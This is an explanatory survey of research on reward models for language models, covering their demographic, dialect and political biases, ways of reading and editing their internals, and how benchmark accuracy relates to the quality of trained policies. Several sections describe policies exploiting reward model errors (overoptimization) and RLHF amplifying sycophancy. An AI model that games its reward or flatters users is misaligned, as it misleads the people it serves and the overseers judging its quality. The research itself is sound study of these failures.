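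The models differed widely in overall fit, but the order of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst matched. Describing the target group in the prompt barely helped, and often made the match worse.

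Converting scores to percentages weakens these results. Scores of 2 and 1 become 73% and 27%, but doubling both scores gives 88% and 12% without changing which option the model prefers. A reward model with small score gaps will look close to any group whose members are evenly divided. Some of the agreement about which groups fit best may therefore reflect how divided the groups are.

The most direct evidence about dialect is a loss of accuracy. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) converted 1,843 non-code examples from RewardBench into African American Language, a variety of English, using rules checked by its speakers. All 17 reward models became less accurate, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one example, a model correctly favoured refusing a request for a partner's iPhone PIN, but after the conversion it favoured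 the answer that gave the PIN away.

The same models also gave lower scores to the converted answers than to the originals, even when the user's question was in African American Language. This is harder to call a fault, because rule-based conversion can sound unnatural, and Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy. On 2,365 texts with human-written versions in both varieties, six reward models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no clear preference. But most of those texts were tweets, and the models scored them without a prompt.

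Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics, similar in length and style. Three open reward models gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. The lean was strong on climate change, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation. Some of the lean could come from GPT-3.5 writing better arguments for one side.

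Two of those three reward models appear to be among Elle's seven, which matched less-educated Southerners best. The results don't strictly contradict each other, since one test uses partisan slogans and the other a broad survey. But neither result supports a simple label such as "left-wing" for everything a reward model favours.

### Copied from raters or inherited from the base model?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised reward model with unlimited data and capacity. Any systematic bias in that model's scores must come from the feedback, and none from the base model. If raters favour answers that affirm their views, the reward model will score those answers higher. Real reward models have limited data, so the base model's preferences can persist wherever the raters' comparisons don't override them.

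An auditor can tell whether a bias comes from the base model or the raters by changing one and holding the other fixed. The gap between agency and communion must come from the base models, because both reward models were trained on the same preference pairs. To show that a bias comes from raters, the auditor would train one base model on different groups' judgements of the same answers. The comparison of ARGO's two populations didn't do this. Training on more preference data should also weaken a preference inherited from the base model and strengthen one copied from raters.

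The demographic and dialect results can't separate the effect of the base model from that of the training data, because the reward models differ in both. Mire and colleagues suggest that African American Language is scarce in preference datasets, which could explain part of the lost accuracy. If so, the fault would come from missing comparisons and could arise even if raters didn't dislike the dialect.

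The political lean probably has a source besides raters' opinions. Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones, starting from pretrained Pythia models that had not been trained on human preference data. After they removed the little political content they found in the factual data, the reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of 12 combinations of model size and dataset. A simple model of word patterns reproduced the lean on only one of the four datasets, so writing style doesn't seem to explain most of it. The lean could come from Pythia's pretraining or from something subtler in the factual data. Repeating the experiment with several unrelated base models would help distinguish these two explanations.

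## What can be read from inside a reward model?

An auditor who has a reward model's weights can change the network's internal activity and see how the score changes, without rewriting any answers. The easiest place to start is the final layer, which computes the score as w·h + b, where h is the list of numbers that represents the whole text (4,096 numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama).

A direction in h is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across that list. Moving h one unit along a direction p changes the score by exactly w·p. If w·p is positive, text that moves h along p gets a higher reward. If w·p is zero, the direction has no effect on the score at this layer, no matter how much information about the text it carries.

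### Finding a direction and removing it

Fein and colleagues used this property to reduce the biases they had measured. For each bias they collected two contrasting sets of answers, such as verbose and concise solutions to the same maths problems, and recorded h for every answer. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the *probe*:

p = (average h of verbose answers − average h of concise answers) / (length of that difference)

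They then subtracted from every activation whatever part of it lay along the probe:

h_new = h − α(p·h)p

With α = 1, this removes the whole component, and smaller values remove part of it.

This invented example uses two numbers instead of 4,096. Suppose verbose answers average (5, 2) and concise ones average (1, −1). The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives p = (0.8, 0.6). Let w = (2, −1) and b = 0.

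| Answer | h | Score | h after removal | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and correct | (2, −1) | 5 | (1.2, −1.6) | 4 |
| Verbose and wrong | (4.6, 2.2) | 7 | (0.6, −0.8) | 2 |

The wrong answer had been winning on verbosity, and removing that component reverses the order.

Because the last layer is linear, an auditor could get the same scores by leaving h unchanged and replacing w with w − α(w·p)p, which is (1.2, −1.6) in the example. The method therefore changes only how much one part of h counts toward the score, not how the network processes the text. It needs no retraining, and most of the probes needed only 500 to about 1,200 examples per dataset.

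### Length, hedging and position

The table shows three biases before and after removal, along with accuracy on RewardBench 2 when the researchers combined the probes. The length gap is the difference in accuracy between concise and verbose correct solutions. The hedging penalty is the drop in accuracy when the correct answer opens with an expression of doubt. Position spread is the standard deviation of accuracy on multiple-choice maths questions as the correct option moves from A to D.

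| Reward model | Length gap (points) | Hedging penalty (points) | Position spread (points) | RewardBench 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34.2 → 0.8 | 9.4 → −3.6 | 27.7 → 4.3 | 26.4 → 25.6 |
| Ai2 Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0 → 6.4 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 10.8 → 7.9 | 79.8 → 77.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 11.8 → 3.0 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 17.2 → 16.0 | 69.8 → 68.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 13.9 → 3.1 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 7.8 → 6.4 | 85.4 → 85.4 |
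| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 → 5.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 7.6 → 7.7 | 89.4 → 88.9 |

The edit worked best on hedging, where the penalty almost disappeared in every model and the remaining preference became more sensible. On MMLU, the leading Skywork model had almost always scored the plain answer above the hedged one. After the edit, it did so on 65.4% of the questions it got right but only 33.7% of those it got wrong, so it usually scored the hedged answer higher when it was wrong.

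The results for length and position are more uneven. The leading Skywork model's length gap barely changed, and its position spread on these questions didn't improve. DeBERTa's length gap closed only because its accuracy on verbose solutions fell to 46.6%, about the same as its accuracy on concise ones.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the probes combined. (The individual figures are higher than the leaderboard's, probably because they average over prompts rather than domains.) Fein and colleagues conclude that accuracy doesn't significantly degrade, but their test only rules out a loss of 5 points or more. The top five models on the leaderboard are spread over about 5 points, so a developer choosing between them might care about a smaller loss.

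The length probe also had some effect outside the maths problems used to build it. Across RewardBench 2, it cut DeBERTa's correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07. In best-of-64 selection on new maths questions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the gain came from DeBERTa. For open-ended requests, the researchers built new probes from the longest and shortest answers to each prompt. In a length-adjusted comparison, the answers selected with these probes beat the original selections for four of the five reward models but did worse for the fifth, the Ai2 model.

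Removing a direction can also destroy information. Fein and colleagues removed the probe directions for the labels in their confidence test. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the correlation between the preferred label and the model's correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For the leading Skywork model, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13, though removing only half the component left the correlation unchanged. The leading model's preference for a confident label evidently contained some information about when the model was right.

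### Why agreement resisted

The probe for sycophancy separated answers that agreed with a user's suggestion from answers that didn't. Removing what it detected often reduced agreement with correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. On BigBench, the leading Skywork model's rate of accepting a wrong suggestion fell from 30.5% to 17.7%, but its rate of accepting a correct suggestion, on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, also fell, from 35.9% to 16.0%. For the Ai2 model on maths questions, the edit raised the rate of accepting wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7% and lowered the rate of accepting correct ones from 96.3% to 27.6%.

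A second experiment suggests why. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier to tell two sets of activations apart, removed the direction it used, and trained another. They measured success with the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of one set above a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For the leading Skywork model, verbose and concise answers were almost perfectly separable at first (0.999) but hardly separable after one removal (0.587). Answers that agreed with a mistake were hard to separate from answers that agreed with a truth from the start (0.613). If the final activation barely distinguishes the two, no edit along a single direction can remove only the agreement with mistakes.

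Fein and colleagues also class sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models as resistant. The evidence is weaker here, because they report no rewards before and after removing a style probe. In the classifier experiment, one removal lowered the score for style to about 0.54 in four of the five models, roughly as low as hedging, but only to 0.621 in the leading Skywork model. Style may well be entangled with quality, as they argue, but these scores don't clearly distinguish it from the biases they call simple.

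### Tracing a score back through the layers

The final activation is a sum to which each layer adds the outputs of two components, an attention block (which moves information between words) and an MLP (which processes the result at each position). *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software toolkit for this kind of analysis, multiplies each component's output by w to get its exact contribution to the score. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an older relative of the leading model, the contributions of the last three MLPs dominated on almost every pair of answers.

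The score may depend little on a component that contributes a lot to it. To test dependence, Nadaf used *activation patching*, which means replacing a component's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one, running the rest of the network again and measuring how much the score changes. In one pair about helpfulness, the last MLP contributed 5.60 points, the most of any component, but patching the late MLPs barely changed the score. Patching the first MLP, whose contribution was unremarkable, changed it by 30.31 points.

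Across all 64 components, the two rankings had an average correlation of −0.26 in the Skywork model and −0.03 in ArmoRM. Each average covers only three pairs of answers, so the exact values mean little. The rankings differ because every later layer works on what the first layers produce. Replacing an early output therefore disrupts everything after it, while other components can often make up for a missing late output. An auditor who wants to know which part of a network causes a preference needs to use patching, and one full pass takes about 30 minutes per pair on a single high-end processor.

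### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find an attribute the auditor has already named, since someone has to collect the two contrasting sets. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for directions without needing a named attribute. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training penalises any difference between that sum and the original activation. Because only a few features can be active at once, researchers hope each will correspond to one recognisable thing, such as profanity or a compliment.

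Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model around this idea, called SARM. They first trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using 50 million passages of general text. At 8 billion parameters, the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active for one text. They then discarded the upper half of the language model and trained a new last layer that computes

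score = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the text, wᵢ is its learned weight and M is the number of features. The training data was an ordinary set of preference pairs from Skywork, with no labels for individual qualities.

The researchers named the features by running SARM on the answers in RM-Bench and having GPT-4o describe what the texts that activated each feature had in common. One feature responds to ethical considerations such as privacy, and another to attempts to get around a restriction. A third, which has a weight of +0.0008, responds to calculations and programming.

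Such a weight is easy to misread because reward models compare answers to the same prompt. If two answers to a programming question activate the programming feature equally, it adds the same amount to both scores and doesn't affect which one wins. To learn what the model prefers, an auditor has to look at features that differ between competing answers. The feature names also only describe examples that activated the features. One of the texts that activated the calculation feature ends with a boxed number, so the feature might partly track that format. Counterfactual pairs with and without the box would help show whether it does.

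Zhang and colleagues report that changing the weights of safety-related features shifted the scores substantially on a target dataset and hardly at all on the original one. The small effect on the original dataset partly follows from the method, because changing a feature's weight can't affect the score of an answer in which that feature is inactive. The experiment does show that the chosen features were active mainly where the researchers expected.

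SARM makes a new reward model readable, but it doesn't explain an existing one. To explain an existing model, an auditor would train an autoencoder on its activations and compute w·d for each feature's direction d, which gives the reward per unit of that feature. Nadaf's toolkit can do this, but Nadaf lists the experiment as future work. The method could also miss a rare quirk, because autoencoders reproduce activations imperfectly and may leave out the part that contains it.

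### Reward models with named scores

Another way to make a reward model readable is to have it give separate scores for named qualities. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this with ArmoRM, which adds 19 linear outputs, or heads, to an existing Llama-based reward model. The original model is frozen, and the heads are fitted to ratings from eight datasets. A small network, the gate, sets each head's weight based on the prompt. For example, the weight on safety should be higher for a dangerous request than for a maths problem. The combined score reached 89.0% on the original RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for the starting model.

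The developers found that most of the heads were strongly correlated with the verbosity head. A high score for "helpfulness" therefore partly reflected length. To correct this, they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each head's score, choosing the multiple that made the correlation zero on one reference dataset.

The gate can be just as hard to interpret. *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, the model's download page, works through an example in which the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The head with the largest weight is "code-complexity". The heads predicted the human ratings reasonably well, giving 2.8 for helpfulness where raters gave 3, and 3.5 for coherence where they gave 4. The odd weight may arise because the heads' scores are correlated. When several scores rise and fall together, many sets of weights produce nearly the same total, and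 nothing in training favors the set that makes sense to a reader.

The accuracy of the labels matters to anyone who uses a head on its own. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes training policies on preferences built from pairs of ArmoRM heads, such as honesty and safety, and then evaluating them with ArmoRM heads. If the honesty head measured something other than honesty, neither the training nor the evaluation would reveal it.

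A forum post from 2026 reports an audit of all 19 heads. It is a weak source because it isn't peer-reviewed and the forum's automatic filter rejected it under a rule against text written with language models. It also names heads for engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, none of which are in the developers' list, so its author may have attached some labels to the wrong outputs. The most usable results concern five qualities that are in both lists and that people had rated in the HelpSteer2 dataset.

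The post tested these heads on pairs of HelpSteer2 answers whose ratings differed clearly on one quality and by at most one point on the others. The verbosity head ordered 95% of its 200 pairs correctly, the complexity head 86% of only 35, and the helpfulness head 67% of 200. This is a fairly easy test, because HelpSteer2 uses the same five scales as HelpSteer, which the developers used to fit these heads. On a separate set of 1,600 answers, the helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.94. If these figures hold up, "verbosity" is an accurate label, while "helpfulness" and "correctness" label nearly the same score.

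The post gives more weight to another result, in which only one head predicted people's choices on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF. This is a poor test of the labels, because an accurate verbosity head should score the wordier answer higher whether or not people liked it. Annotators also judged part of that dataset on harmlessness, where a refusal can rightly beat a more helpful answer.

### What does a successful intervention prove?

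When removing a direction reduces a bias, the score must have depended on something along that direction, at least for the answers tested. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between length and reward, but it doesn't show that the direction contains only the attribute it was named after.

Removing the hedging probe's direction from one of the Skywork models, for example, cut the average gap between chosen and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 from 20.22 points to 5.23. The answers in that benchmark differ mainly in accuracy, safety and relevance, so a direction that carried only hedging shouldn't account for three quarters of the gap. Fein and colleagues interpret the smaller gaps as a sign that spurious influences have gone. It seems at least as likely that the probe also captured a general signal of quality, and that accuracy held up because other directions rank the answers in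 the same order. The smaller gaps could still matter in training. If every gap shrank to a quarter of its size, the effect on the training objective would be the same as quadrupling the KL penalty.

Nadaf's results with named directions raise the same doubt. In the older Skywork model, moving the activation toward any of the six directions tested raised the reward, including "confidence" and "hedging", which should be near opposites. This suggests that the directions share a component unrelated to their names. Moving toward "agreement" raised the reward most, even though the same model strongly penalised sycophantic answers in a test with two pairs.

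A linear last layer gives a straight-line response to movement along any direction, including a random one, so the straight-line response to these movements does not support Nadaf's claim that the network represents the concepts as directions. The size of each effect was also almost exactly 2.9 times the direction's alignment with w, so the intervention added little to what could already be read from the weights.

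An auditor can make such evidence more specific by also removing random directions and directions for unrelated attributes, and checking that these don't have the same effect. The auditor can also test the removal on counterfactual pairs. Removing a hedging direction should change how adding a hedge affects an answer's score, but leave the effects of lists, jargon and factual errors roughly unchanged.

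Even a clean result holds only for the kind of answers tested. Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores on a fixed set of answers can't confirm a correction, even for an auditor who knows the true quality of every answer. The same limit applies to editing activations, because a policy trained on the edited scores may produce answers that the probe never encountered.

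## Does a higher benchmark score mean a better trained policy?

Benchmark scores are a good guide to which reward model will pick the best of several finished answers, but a much weaker one to which will train the best policy, especially among reward models that already score well.

### The measured reward rises while the true reward peaks and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the standard account of what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect reward model for too long. Collecting enough human votes to track quality throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

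The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. For best-of-N, the gold score followed the curve

gain in gold reward = d(α − βd)

where α describes how fast quality improves at first and β how fast the proxy's errors eat into the improvement. The slope of this curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/2β. That is the peak, and the gain there is α²/4β.

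Best-of-N has a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, so the distance d can be calculated from the number of samples. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gain then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 150 samples. Sixteen samples give d = 1.35 and achieve 90% of that gain. The whole gain disappears only at d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples. With these invented values, best-of-N with an ordinary number of samples would never reach the harmful part of the curve.

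For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting curve was d(α − β log d), with its own α and β. It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy to get the same improvement, so equal distances don't mean equal amounts of optimisation in the two methods.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early, in that it didn't raise the gold score at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

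They also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, and found weak evidence for this. If it held generally, a developer could learn most of what they need to know from a benchmark. But these proxies all had the same architecture and were trained on labels from the same labeller, so they probably made similar kinds of errors.

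The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy directly on preference pairs. The effect of the amount of preference data is less settled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount but found no explicit law for its effect.

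### Equally accurate reward models, unequal policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, but randomly reversed a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies. For each pair, they divided the improvement from optimising the proxy by the improvement from optimising the gold model with the same settings.

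Accuracy on RewardBench had a correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-N, which accounts for about 57% of the variation between policies. For proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the correlation was 0.64, which accounts for about 41%. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. That is a little harsh, but reward models with similar accuracy did lead to policies of clearly different quality.

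Random errors alone wouldn't produce the fall in gold reward. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. An accuracy of 75% would then mean that half of any gain in the proxy's score is real, and an accuracy of 90% that about nine tenths of it is. The true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy's, but it would never fall. In one set of best-of-N runs, where the gold model was trained on data with 15% of the labels reversed, the gold score fell under nearly all the proxies. When the gold model was trained on unaltered labels, the score hardly fell. So something other than independent noise contributed to the fall in the first set, and the proxies' accuracy didn't reveal it.

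Accuracy best predicted best-of-N results when the benchmark compared middling answers with poor ones, and PPO results when it compared very good answers with middling ones. This is probably because PPO changes the policy more, so the reward model ends up comparing mostly good answers. Matching the benchmark's subject to that of the prompts helped only with best-of-N. Accuracy on maths pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on maths prompts, but only 0.15 with PPO results on the same prompts.

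### A test with human voters

Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained policies. They had nine highly rated reward models each score 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen answer, and another drawn at random from the ranking became the rejected one. They used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes.

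The best of the nine policies scored 1216 and the worst 1172, which means the best wins about 56% of votes against the worst. The untrained Llama scored 1178. Four policies scored slightly lower, though within the margin of error, so training on those four reward models' preferences brought no measurable benefit. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy, while one with 8 billion produced the second best.

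Scores on PPE, the same researchers' benchmark, had a 77% correlation with these results, while scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with them. Accuracy on human votes predicted the outcome better than accuracy on questions with checkable answers, as one might expect when the outcome is itself a human vote. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories also predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

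The 77% is very uncertain because it comes from only nine policies. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 20% to 95%. The researchers also compared many measures on the same nine policies, and the best measure in such a comparison usually looks better than it would on new data.

### RewardBench 2 and the advice to copy the recipe

Malik and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. For best-of-N, they used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 model that had not yet had preference training. The prompts came from seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average result of the answers it chose on the seven tests.

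They then trained the same model by PPO with 17 of the reward models. The model averaged 54.1 over nine tests before training. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, so the benchmark could identify those. But reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, about level with a version of the model trained by DPO, which averaged 60.3 on the tests.

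Some top-scoring reward models did much worse than this. The biggest drop came when the reward model and the policy descended from different models, for example when a reward model built on Llama Instruct trained the Tulu policy. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model (its data and training settings) to a model from the policy's own lineage. Using the highest-scoring reward model directly is riskier. They didn't establish why lineage matters so much. They also tested only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy, so the effect could differ across unrelated model families.

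### Why the results differ

Whether a higher benchmark score means a better trained policy depends a good deal on the optimisation method. Best-of-N chooses among answers the policy already gives and uses only the order of their scores, which is what accuracy measures, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the gaps between scores, and it changes which answers the reward model has to score next.

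The DPO experiment falls between the two. Each reward model ranked answers from the untrained policy once, and training used only the resulting pairs. The policy therefore could not earn a high score by finding a new kind of answer that the reward model overrated. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO might have given different results.

The correlation also depends on how much the reward models vary in quality. Malik and colleagues' 113 included weak ones, which a benchmark can easily separate from strong ones. The correlation across all reward models could therefore be high even if there were almost none among the few that a developer would seriously consider.

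The studies also measured success differently. Wen and colleagues used another reward model, Frick and colleagues used votes, and Malik and colleagues used tests of skill. For each PPO run, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy from partway through training. This is sensible for a developer who can measure quality during training, but it hides any later decline. An average over skill tests would not show whether a policy had become more flattering without getting worse at maths.

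### An accurate reward model can still teach slowly

The gaps between reward scores, which accuracy does not measure, determine how fast reinforcement learning changes the policy. Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a prompt, A, B and C, from best to worst, and gives each a third of the time. One reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, ranking all three pairs correctly. Another scores them 0.9, 0 and 0.1, wrongly placing C above B.

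In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has a *logit*, a number that determines its probability. One update changes the logit by the answer's probability times its advantage times a step size, which is 1 here.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model's score | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Advantage | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Probability after one update | 33.4% | 33.3% | 33.2% |
| Second model's score | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
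| Advantage | +0.57 | −0.33 | −0.23 |
| Probability after one update | 39.9% | 29.6% | 30.6% |

The policy gives the best answer more than half the time after three updates with the second reward model, compared with about 135 updates with the first. The second model's mistake does little harm at this stage, because B and C both lose probability to A.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general version of this result. Their central quantity is the reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the answers the policy now gives to a prompt:

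average of (r(y) − average r)², over answers y drawn from the policy

In the example, the reward variance is 0.00007 for the first reward model and 0.16 for the second. The theorem gives a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. If V is a thousand times smaller, the bound is ten times larger. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's own score.

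When all the likely answers score about the same, making one of them more common barely changes the average score. The gradient, which determines how training changes the policy's weights, is therefore close to zero. Razin and colleagues also show that the gradient can't grow quickly from there. They prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast, provided it scores one very good answer far above the rest.

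Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model might give a weak model's answers widely different scores and a strong model's answers nearly the same score. The best reward model for one policy may therefore be a poor choice for another, and a leaderboard that gives each reward model a single score can't show this.

### Testing the theory on language models

Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using ArmoRM as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models, each with a different share of training pairs from the policy's own answers and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the six and ArmoRM itself.

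| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own-answer pairs | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on 50% own-answer pairs | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained on 0% own-answer pairs | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| True order, shrunken gaps | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM (the true reward) | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

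Training on the reward model with shrunken gaps raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward. That advantage disappeared with longer training. The true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models, and could fall as the policy began to exploit their errors.

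After one pass of training, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers, and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers had built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so, as Razin and colleagues also say, the negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule.

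High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four published reward models and several policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match. The best reward model changed with the policy and wasn't always the most accurate one.

### What rescaling the rewards changes

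Slow learning is partly a problem of units, since multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 without changing the ranking. Whether rescaling helps depends on the kind a developer uses.

One kind of rescaling puts each reward model's scores on a common overall scale. Razin and colleagues did this before comparing variances, so the differences in their table aren't just differences in units. A reward model can still score one policy's answers almost alike, even if its scores vary widely overall. Suppose the first reward model gives −1 to a fourth answer that the policy almost never produces. Overall rescaling would leave the scores for A, B and C close together near the top of the range.

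Another kind of normalization is applied separately to each prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. In the three-answer example, this turns the first reward model's advantages into +1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the second's into +1.41, −0.83 and −0.58. One update now raises A to 47% under the first reward model and 50% under the second. The first, more accurate reward model now raises A almost as much as the second, and it also ranks B above C.

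This works so well because the example has no noise. A random error of about 0.02 in each score would hardly affect gaps like those between 0.9, 0 and 0.1, but it would often reverse the order of scores 0.01 apart. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the errors along with the real differences, so the policy would move quickly in a partly random direction. The division also gives a prompt whose answers are about equally good as much influence as one whose answers differ greatly.

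Sampling causes a similar problem even if the scores contain no errors. Training estimates the gradient from a few answers per prompt, and when the true gradient is tiny, chance differences between samples can outweigh it. Razin and colleagues suggest this is why multiplying all the rewards by a constant didn't change the trends in their preliminary tests. Another possible reason is that Adam, the standard method for applying updates, largely cancels a constant factor, as Gao and colleagues note.

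The theorem describes training without division by the standard deviation. Razin and colleagues report that its practical implications also hold under GRPO, which does divide by it, so the division doesn't seem to make accuracy a sufficient test. Sampling more answers per prompt or training reward models to leave wider gaps between scores would be more promising remedies, but the paper leaves both to future work.

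### Do newer studies agree?

The main follow-up, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* by Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), strengthens the case against relying on accuracy. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They measured accuracy on the same prompts they used to train the language models, which should have made it more predictive, but its correlation with the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Results were similar when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 and when they replaced their usual algorithm with GRPO.

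This is well below the 0.64 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO. The most likely reason is that their reward models differed only in how many labels were reversed, whereas these 13 were chosen to be diverse. Both this study and Razin and colleagues' study used ArmoRM as the truth, which is a weakness because its developers had to correct its scores for verbosity. But both groups saw similar trends when they used a different reward model as the truth, and Shang and colleagues also saw them with a GPT model as judge.

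They explain the weak correlation by showing that some ranking errors do no harm. If a bad answer scores below the policy's current average, training will usually make it rarer, whether or not it ranks above some other bad answer. Errors on answers the policy almost never gives also have little effect.

Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82, so the best and mediocre answers both have large positive advantages. But the size of the update depends on probability times advantage, so the push toward the mediocre answer is about 90 times stronger. The policy settles on that answer and may take a very long time to leave it. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre answer a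 low score, the policy would learn the best answer without settling on the mediocre one first.

Shang and colleagues used this to design a measure that does not count an error if every wrong answer scores below the policy's average reward. It usually predicted the outcome better than plain accuracy, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. It requires sampling answers from the policy, which takes little compute compared with training.

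Generative reward models have a similar problem. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, with nearly equal accuracy. One scored 87.9% and the other 88.5% on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, and they were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. When each was used to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, the reward rose in both runs. But the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

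The researchers think RRM-32B was often right for the wrong reasons, such as preferring a kind reply because it had bullet points. Gemini 3 Pro compared the models' written explanations with reference explanations it had produced. On RewardBench 2, it judged the reasoning unsound in 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. However, a written explanation may not reflect what decided the verdict. Qwen3-14B also shares the policy's model family and generation, so the lineage effect Malik and colleagues found could explain some of the difference.

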